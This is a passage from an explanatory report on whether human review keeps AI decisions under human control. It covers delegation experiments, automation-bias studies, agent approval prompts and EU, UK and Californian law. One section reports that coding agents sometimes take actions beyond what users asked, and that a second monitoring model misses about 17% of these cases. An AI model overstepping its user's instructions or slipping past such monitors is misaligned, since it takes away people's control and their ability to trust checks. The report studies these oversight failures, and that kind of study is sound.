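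A company that looked only at the average premium of 5% would miss this. At that premium, the train is worth 68.3, still less than the flight, so the company would conclude that it should book the flight for everyone. It would also struggle to identify the exceptions with a general questionnaire. Freundt and colleagues compared the premium with five standard measures of how much control people feel they have, or want, over their lives, and found no clear relationship with any. Men and people who said they liked taking risks tended to have higher premiums, but these traits would be a poor basis for deciding whose travel plans to change.

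These figures only illustrate how the premium works, because nobody has shown that people value choosing a train the way they value choosing a lottery. The premium could be much higher for a traveller who has given up flying on principle, and close to zero for someone on a routine business trip. It might also fall over a long day. Freundt and colleagues warn that how much people value choosing may depend heavily on context.

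### Whether people object to AI or to letting go

If an experiment lets people delegate a decision only to an AI, their refusal cannot show that they distrust AI, because they might have refused to delegate it to a person too.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. They asked each participant how willing they were to delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants used both agents too little, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf infer that much of what researchers call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that perform well, may be a general preference for making one's own decisions.

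This fits the coin-toss result, where people also minded a machine less than a person. It does not show that people are comfortable with AI in general. In hiring and forecasting, people can measure who did better, and participants who might accept an AI's forecast might not accept its advice about a divorce. Some may also have kept their decisions because they didn't believe the agents were better, whatever the experimenters told them.

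People also care about the form in which they get help from the same AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each:

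- An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had proposed.
- A Delegate made the move for the player.

The Advisor, the Coach and the Delegate all used the same language model, which was better at the game than people were. 44% of participants liked the Advisor best, and only 19% preferred the Delegate. Groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in every version, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored them.

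A good trade in this game benefits both sides, and players not using the AI gained 21.6% when others delegated to it. The evidence that delegating raised a player's own earnings was only suggestive, so someone who preferred the Advisor may have given up little money while costing the other players more. The control premium is therefore hard to treat as a private matter, at least where people's decisions affect one another.

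The bargaining experiment also cannot show whether people object to AI in particular, because it had no human delegate to compare the AI with. A player who doubted the AI would want a veto over its moves, but so would a player who trusted it completely and enjoyed bargaining.

People's reluctance to delegate decisions to AI can change with experience. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments with games in which people could play for themselves or delegate. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, and less likely if playing for themselves had earned them more. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, concludes from an experiment that how people weigh control against other benefits depends on the context, and that a general dislike of algorithms is too simple an explanation.

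These experiments suggest that much of the reluctance to delegate comes from giving up any control. They provide much less evidence about which decisions people want to keep, because few people have strong feelings about the coloured chips used in them.

### What people would hand over in daily life

Surveys can ask about decisions that matter to people, but respondents have nothing at stake when they answer, so surveys are weaker evidence of how much people value choosing than experiments in which they can pay real money to choose a lottery. The most useful survey for this question is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), in which Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues questioned 289 US adults between April and July 2026.

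The researchers wrote 45 use cases, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one from every area. Their main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do for them if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area of life | Average amount people would hand over |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
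| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Professional work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Travel has the highest score, but this does not clearly favour the agent that books without asking. The score of 2.40 is between "a moderate amount" and "a lot". Only 21.1% of the answers about travel were that the AI should do everything, and 10.4% were that it should do nothing.

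The highest and lowest averages differ by less than one point, while people's answers within each area cover the whole scale. In personal finance, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". Even in mental health, where 31.8% wanted no AI at all, 10.0% wanted it to do everything. Some of this spread arises because people saw different tasks within an area, and each task had fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few to compare tasks reliably. These averages are weak grounds for labelling a whole area of life suitable or unsuitable for automation.

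Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how strongly each attitude was associated with wanting more automation, holding the other attitudes and the area of life constant. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest association. Each extra point on the five-point trust scale went with wanting 0.47 points more automation, so two extra points of trust went with a difference about as large as the gap between travel and mental health.

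People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points more) or expected it to save them money (0.07 more for each point on the scale). They wanted less if they worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 less for each point). People who wanted the AI to take the lead also tended to want more automation, but the two attitudes are nearly the same.

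None of this shows what causes what. People may hand over more tasks because they trust the system, or they may come to trust it because a task they handed over went well. People who like automation are also more likely to have tried AI.

People worried a good deal about privacy, especially in finance and mental health, but this concern was not a separate predictor. Neither was the effect they thought a task had on their identity, their long-term well-being, or the well-being of people they cared about. The second result does not quite fit the view of philosophers who would protect the decisions that shape a life. Such effects may matter mainly by changing how much people trust the AI, or people may not think very hard about their identity when answering a survey about imaginary agents.

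On a scale from 1 to 5, the survey's respondents gave average trust ratings of 3.02 to an AI agent, 3.41 to a human worker, and 3.43 to a human and an AI working together. They trusted human workers more than AI, whereas Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. The two results are compatible, because someone can consider a person more trustworthy and still prefer not to give that person control. The tasks were also very different. Trust in AI was lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 2.49, where it is easy to understand why people would object to AI in particular and not just to giving up control.

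When Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they would like AI to do a task, 66.2% of the usable answers mentioned some kind of assistance, 48.0% mentioned the AI doing the task itself, and 25.6% mentioned both. One person wanted an agent to find suitable times for an appointment but to ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for letting AI do much of the work while people keep the final say, although only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for a review, a veto or the final decision. They may be right, because many people could take such control for granted, but others may not want it.

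The respondents were not typical of the public. More than half used language models at least daily, 61.9% had a positive view of AI, and only people who had used AI before could take part. People who avoid AI would probably delegate less. The effect of using real agents is harder to predict, because a first mistake might discourage people, while a few months of having their bookings made for them might make them more willing to delegate.

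### AI in professional roles

All of these were tasks that respondents might do themselves. People may judge AI differently when it takes over a job that someone else does for them or to them.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about ten uses of AI. About half judged AI in five professional roles: a lawyer, a primary school teacher, an IT support specialist, a telemarketer, and an official who interviews people to decide whether they qualify for government support. The others judged five personal uses, all related to health, ranging from suggesting tastier healthy food to giving a medical assessment before a consultation. For each use, participants said whether anyone should develop such a system, whether they would use it, and what would change their minds.

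Participants were more accepting of the personal uses and disagreed more about the professional ones. They were less accepting of AI in jobs that require more education, and of personal uses in higher risk categories under the EU's AI Act. Every personal use was about health, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a use being personal from the effect of its being about health. A personal use outside health, such as household accounting, might have been as divisive as an AI lawyer.

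People may disagree partly because they imagine themselves in different positions. Someone thinking about an AI lawyer could imagine being a client who can't afford a human one, a paralegal who expects to lose their job, or a defendant with a great deal to lose. If an AI did the job of the official who decides on government support, most people would be in the position of the person being decided about, so a participant who objects to that system is not defending their own power to choose.

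Mun and colleagues also sorted the reasons people gave. Some people weighed a use's benefits against its drawbacks. They might support an AI lawyer because it would be cheap, or oppose it because it might miss a deadline. Others appealed to a rule, such as that children should be taught by a human being. People who rejected a use appealed to rules more often, and these appeals tended to accompany worries about the use's effect on society. Several of the rules concerned empathy or human contact. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly on whether a reason weighed benefits and drawbacks or appealed to a rule.

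Acceptance was lower among participants who were not men and among those who knew more about the ethics of AI. This complicates the finding that people who have used AI for a task want more of it. Familiarity with a tool may increase acceptance, while familiarity with the arguments about it may reduce acceptance, so more knowledge would not necessarily persuade opponents.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025, summarised by Wheeler and colleagues), Shao and colleagues examined what workers wanted from AI across 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

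That gap has at least three possible explanations. Workers may be protecting their jobs, they may enjoy the parts of the work that experts would automate, or they may know something the experts don't. Supermarket managers who understand why two employees can't share a shift would be an example of the last, and their objection would be evidence about how well the software is likely to perform. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so experts would probably now say that fewer tasks need human involvement. Workers who objected because the systems weren't good enough may also have changed their minds, but those who objected for other reasons have little cause to.

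### Five reasons to disagree about the same use

The experiments and surveys point to five causes of disagreement, and two people can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose several people each have to give a speech at a sibling's wedding, and all refuse an offer to have AI write it.

| Cause | Why someone might refuse | Could a better system change their mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the system | They expect a bland speech | Yes, if they come to believe it writes well |
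| Stakes | A misjudged joke would start a family row | Partly, since mistakes would be rarer but just as painful |
| Meaning of the activity | Writing the speech is part of celebrating the sibling | Probably not |
| Taste for choosing | They like deciding what to say | No, but a much better speech might make up for it |
| Moral rules | They think a couple is owed the speaker's own words | Not usually |

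Better performance is most likely to increase support for automation by changing people's beliefs about the system, because trust is strongly associated with wanting automation. But those beliefs do not automatically change when a system improves. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than a human. They also cite evidence that patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. Patients with that fear would learn little from an average success rate and would need to know how well the system performs for patients like them.

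The stakes of using AI for the same task differ from person to person. A tourist and an asylum seeker may both need a translation, but a mistake could get the tourist the wrong meal and the asylum seeker deported. The tourist might therefore use an AI system that the asylum seeker refuses, even if they trust it equally. Halving the system's error rate would halve the asylum seeker's risk, but that risk might still be too high for them to use it. Survey evidence on the effect of stakes is mixed. Mun and colleagues found that people were less accepting of riskier uses, but Wheeler and colleagues found that personal consequences did not predict how much people would delegate.

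People may also want to keep a task because they find meaning in doing it. Wheeler and colleagues' survey asked people how much they would hand over to an AI that could do the whole task, and those who feared a less fulfilling life still wanted less automation. The association was small, with the most worried people willing to hand over only about 0.3 points less on average than the least worried. But that average covers 45 tasks, including some that few people expect to be fulfilling, such as cancelling a subscription, so it could easily hide a few that matter a great deal to particular people. For someone who loves cooking, an app that plans better dinners can't replace the pleasure of making them, but the same person might be delighted to have it do the shopping.

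In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, no result could be better than any other, so the remaining preference for choosing was a taste for choosing itself. Better performance does not remove this taste, but it can outweigh it. The traveller who valued the self-chosen train at 74.1 lost out when the flight was worth 70 and would gain if it were worth 80. This taste is also the cause of disagreement that most clearly works in both directions. More than a quarter of participants would pay to avoid choosing, and an agent that keeps asking such people what they want serves them worse. This finding lends some support to the idea that many of the users who liked having a chatbot take over their personal decisions really did want to defer.

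Better performance by an AI can weaken a moral rule against using it only if the rule depends on performance. Someone who says that AI must never diagnose patients may, when pressed, turn out to mean that it makes too many mistakes. Their rule is then a belief about the system, stated more strongly. Susienka argues that a defendant is owed a human judge even if an AI would produce equal results, so a lower error rate would not answer her argument.

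Rules also differ from the other causes because they apply to what other people do. Someone who thinks that couples are owed the speaker's own words may object when a neighbour gets AI to write a speech, at least if it is for their own wedding, while someone who simply enjoys writing speeches has no reason to. Letting people set their own agents to ask or not to ask would therefore settle many disagreements about taste and meaning, because the lottery gambler, the keen cook and the tired traveller can each have what they want. It would not settle the dispute over AI officials who decide on government support. A person who believes that claimants are owed a human decision won't be satisfied just because they can have one themselves, and a claimant who prefers the machine may resent having to wait for a human because of someone else's principle.

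## Whether human review and override keep the decision in human hands

A common compromise in disputes like the one over AI officials is to let the system decide and have a person check the result. All three views of harm rely on this check, and assume that whoever can override the system still makes the decision. People who think that losing a choice is bad in itself object less to a system they can stop. Defenders of the comparative account want someone to catch bad results. People who agree to let an AI agent act for them often do so because they expect to be able to take the decision back.

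The power to override is only formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with formal authority loses real authority to a better-informed subordinate. Reviewers of automated decisions can easily end up in the same position, and their employers often put them in it.

### How reviewers lose real authority

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A program flagged treatments that did not match a list of approved ones for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the reporting. If the figure is right, the doctors had no time to open a patient's file, so the program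 in effect decided the claims, which shows that even very simple software can take over a decision.

More time helps only if reviewers can tell when to use it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare AI with an MRI scanner. Radiologists know that a scan will be unreliable if the patient does not hold their breath, and they can pause when they see this happen. AI systems rarely give such warnings, and they can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Users may know that a system is right 95% of the time without knowing which cases are in the other 5%. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people therefore rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

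Employers can also penalize staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need in rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who strayed from it risked discipline. UnitedHealth described the prediction as a guide, but employees who can lose their jobs for departing from it have little real authority, even if they know the patient well.

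Smaller burdens can have the same effect. Suppose that overriding a system takes a reviewer 20 minutes of paperwork, while approving its output takes one click. One bad approval in 50 comes to light, and she then spends ten hours dealing with the consequences. A bad approval takes up 12 minutes of her time on average, so she saves time by approving the output even when she is certain that it is wrong. If the paperwork took five minutes, she would save time by overriding whenever she thought the system was more than about 42% likely to be wrong.

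These pressures often occur together. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but Niklas (2019), writing for AlgorithmWatch, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100, among other reasons because they lacked time, feared what supervisors would say or believed the computer was objective. These reasons suggest that the software's accuracy does not explain the low rate of changes.

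### Automation bias

The Polish clerks' faith in the computer is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow advice that other evidence contradicts.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges and track a target in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, which was usually but not always reliable. These students missed 41% of the problems the computer failed to report, while students without it missed 3%. When the gauges showed that the computer's instructions were wrong, students still followed them about 65% of the time. They could see the gauges throughout and knew the gauges were accurate.

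Experts are less prone to this but still quite susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
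| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, but they still misclassified over half the mammograms. An organisation that gives review to its most junior staff because most outputs need no correction would therefore save money but rely on the reviewers least likely to catch errors.

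Training in the use of AI does not reliably solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they did not have to read or follow. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for doctors with error-free advice. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients.

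Making a system more accurate can also make its reviewers worse at finding the errors that remain. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among other objects, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Suppose that reviewers of automated decisions behave in the same way. If a system made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, they would catch 84 and miss 16. If a better system made ten mistakes, they would catch seven and miss three. The people subject to the decisions are better off with the second system because fewer mistakes reach them. But its reviewers read 1,000 cases to change seven, and they miss a larger share of the mistakes. This is progress on the comparative account, but for someone who wants a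 human being to be in control, it is a gradual loss of control caused by the machine's improvement.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers show automation bias, but they also override systems that are right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. These appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested much weaker systems than those of 2026. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still informative.

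People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But on average, the combination did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, whereas adding people lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI outperformed them.

One likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust help with it. As AI has overtaken people on more tasks, human review has probably come to worsen the result in more cases. Some reviewers may still improve decisions even where the average reviewer does not. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's data, a minority of judges overrode an algorithm well.

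In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were based on separate evidence, although the AI and the radiologists relied mostly on the same image.

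Overriding a system when it is right is the opposite mistake to automation bias. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves the decision to the system and adds nothing to its accuracy, while one who overrides often keeps control but may make the result worse. Review can preserve both control and quality only if the reviewer overrides the right cases. That requires information the system lacks, such as the clinical history in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which was not available to the AI.

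### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can ask for too many approvals, because one task may involve dozens of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks permission before actions such as running commands. Anthropic (2026) reported that users approve 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that users are rubber-stamping requests. If ten of every 1,000 requests are harmful, the 70 that users refuse could include all ten or none of them. To measure control, researchers would need to know how often users approve the harmful requests.

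Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

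That interpretation is plausible, and an interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, since nobody interrupts by habit. But an agent supervised this way acts without waiting for approval, which matters more to a traveller with a non-refundable ticket than to a programmer who can restore yesterday's files. Software developers can also read what the agent is doing, whereas most people who ask an agent to handle an insurance claim could not tell which step was wrong.

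Approving a whole plan in advance reduces the number of requests, but people are not very good at this either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Users could edit the agent's plan and then supervise the steps. This worked well when the plan was good and users got involved where the agent needed them, but they tended to trust plausible plans even when those plans were wrong. Even careful users can approve only what the agent proposes, so a traveller asked to confirm a flight may never learn that there was a train.

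Anthropic's auto mode replaces many of the requests for the user's approval with a second AI model, which blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for. The second model missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. This may well be better than a tired person clicking "yes", and it is certainly better than no check, but the user has now delegated the review as well as the work. Under the view that harm depends on agreement, this is acceptable if the user understands the arrangement, though it is difficult to call it human control over each action.

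### Green's objection and a reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, for the reasons given in research on automation bias.

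His second point is that the policies can help agencies adopt flawed tools and shift the blame for their errors. Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that often misjudges which families are at risk. When critics point out the errors, the agency replies that a caseworker always makes the final decision. This reply makes the tool look safe without changing it, and the agency may be able to adopt something the public would otherwise have rejected. When a decision goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the software's maker can point out that its product is only advisory. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had described a similar pattern in accidents with automated machines, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

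Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. Agencies could still use human review, but they could not rely on review that nobody had tested.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible child neglect and decide which to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score for each call, and for a time a software fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores displayed with those the tool should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This was true even though staff did not know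 about the fault, and even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval.

The call workers had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that did not fit what they knew. Participants in Skitka and colleagues' simulation also had accurate gauges but often ignored them, so having independent information does not ensure that people use it. Unlike those participants, the call workers were professionals doing their usual job, and they considered each call before deciding what to do. Cigna's doctors were also professionals with access to files, but at 1.2 seconds per case they had no time to read them.

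Designers can encourage people to think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or click to ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer preference may therefore choose one that leads people to accept more wrong advice.

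Proper review also takes a lot of time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, and a reviewer with 30 hours needs 20 minutes to assess a case independently. She can assess 90 cases properly or glance at all 1,000 for less than two minutes each. Her employer would learn much more about how well the system works if she reviewed 90, some chosen at random and others because they are unusual. But the other 910 people would get no human review unless they asked for it.

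The Allegheny evidence limits Green's argument more than it refutes it. It shows that some reviewers can catch a system's mistakes, which is a reason not to give up on review. But it does not help an agency whose reviewers have neither the information nor the time to do so. Requiring evidence in advance, as Green demands, is a sensible way to identify such agencies.

### A right to refuse an automated decision

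A loan applicant cannot inspect the bank's review process, and would not be able to override the result anyway. For people decided about, control has to come from law. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that meets two conditions:

- The decision comes solely from automated processing of data.
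- It has legal effects on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is the regulation's own example.

The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health. Other articles entitle the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

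Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, human review takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm".

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

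The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, and SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would owe her nothing.

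In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, and the judgment placed legal duties on the company whose score had real authority. A score probably does not count as a decision under the ruling if the lender treats it as one consideration among several and often lends to people with low scores. How often an organisation disagrees with its software can therefore be evidence of who is deciding.

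In February 2025, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. An applicant can use such an explanation to contest the decision, for example by correcting a wrong address that lowered their score.

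### Uber's human reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as meaningful review. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected what looked like fraud. The drivers argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that specialist staff investigated the cases its software flagged, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court accepted Uber's argument in 2021.

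In April 2023, the appeal court disagreed, finding that human involvement in these decisions had been little more than symbolic. No member of staff had spoken to the drivers about the accusations before Uber closed their accounts, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The court concluded that the decisions were automated and that losing access to the app affected the drivers significantly, so Uber had to explain how it had made the decisions.

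The number of reviewers made no difference, since two people looking at the same fraud signal see little more than one would. A conversation with a driver might have supplied new information, such as an innocent reason for an odd route. The court ruled on how Uber had decided and did not find that Uber was wrong about the fraud. The ruling partly reflected Uber's failure to provide evidence about its process. A company with better records of the same quick reviews might have done better in court without giving its drivers more protection.

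### The rules in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to move away from it.

The main practical change concerns the contract exception. At present, a lender may struggle to show that automation was necessary if a loan officer could have made the decision. A recital explaining the proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let a lender automate the decision even if a human could also make it.

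Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Bird & Bird's *The Data Omnibus* calls it a "minor flexing" of the rules. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights group EDRi, warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could justify automation simply by designing a business that depends on it. Her concern seems reasonable, because almost any online lender could say that its service depends on instant decisions. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a human review afterwards, but how much that helps them would depend on the quality of the review.

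The proposal is not law, and this part of it may not survive. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not include Article 22 in its list of the position's main changes to the GDPR.

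In June, a joint draft report in the European Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by late October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). For now, the original Article 22 applies.

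The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

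Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias does little to prevent it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. The law does not limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that has a significant negative effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a human made the final decision. A rejected job applicant could use it to find out whether the recruiter had relied on a score.

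The EU has postponed most of this. Parliament approved changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the law was adopted on 29 June. Under the agreement described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules have also been postponed. People therefore probably won't be able to use it much before December 2027.

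Liberties, a civil liberties group, also criticised the changes for weakening the duty to teach staff about AI, which it sees as part of human oversight.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives newer protection to drivers like those in the Uber case. It has its own rules on human oversight and review (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*), and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human being to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. It also bars companies from punishing reviewers for overriding the software, which addresses the pressure that UnitedHealth's staff described. Neither rule guarantees that the reviewer will spend more than a second on each case.

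Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, without having to fit one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data still face restrictions close to the old ones. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so adding a token reviewer should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

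California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. Human review exempts a system only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, which is close to the test that Uber failed in Amsterdam.

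A business does not have to offer the Californian opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. A tenant who wants a person to consider their application from the start may therefore get human review only after the software has rejected it.

| Rule | What it mainly protects | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A limited choice about who decides, which the person can give up by agreement; the right to contest protects the result | In force; amendment under negotiation |
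| AI Act, Article 14 | The result, by reducing risks to health, safety and rights | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The result, indirectly, because an explanation helps people challenge it | Probably of little use before December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The result, through correction afterwards; agreement matters mainly for sensitive data | In force |
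| California's rules | A choice to opt out, or the result if the business offers an appeal instead | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |

"Agreement" means different things in these laws. A person who gives explicit consent under Article 22 agrees to the automation itself. The contract exception is much weaker evidence of such agreement, because someone can apply for a loan without having a view on whether a person or a machine should assess the application.

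These rules would do little to protect the traveller whose agent booked a flight. California's list of significant decisions does not include travel, and the European and British rules were written for people whom an organisation judges rather than people whose own software acts for them. How much control the traveller keeps depends almost entirely on how the agent's maker designed it to ask for approval.

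## What can go wrong with automation that could not go wrong by hand

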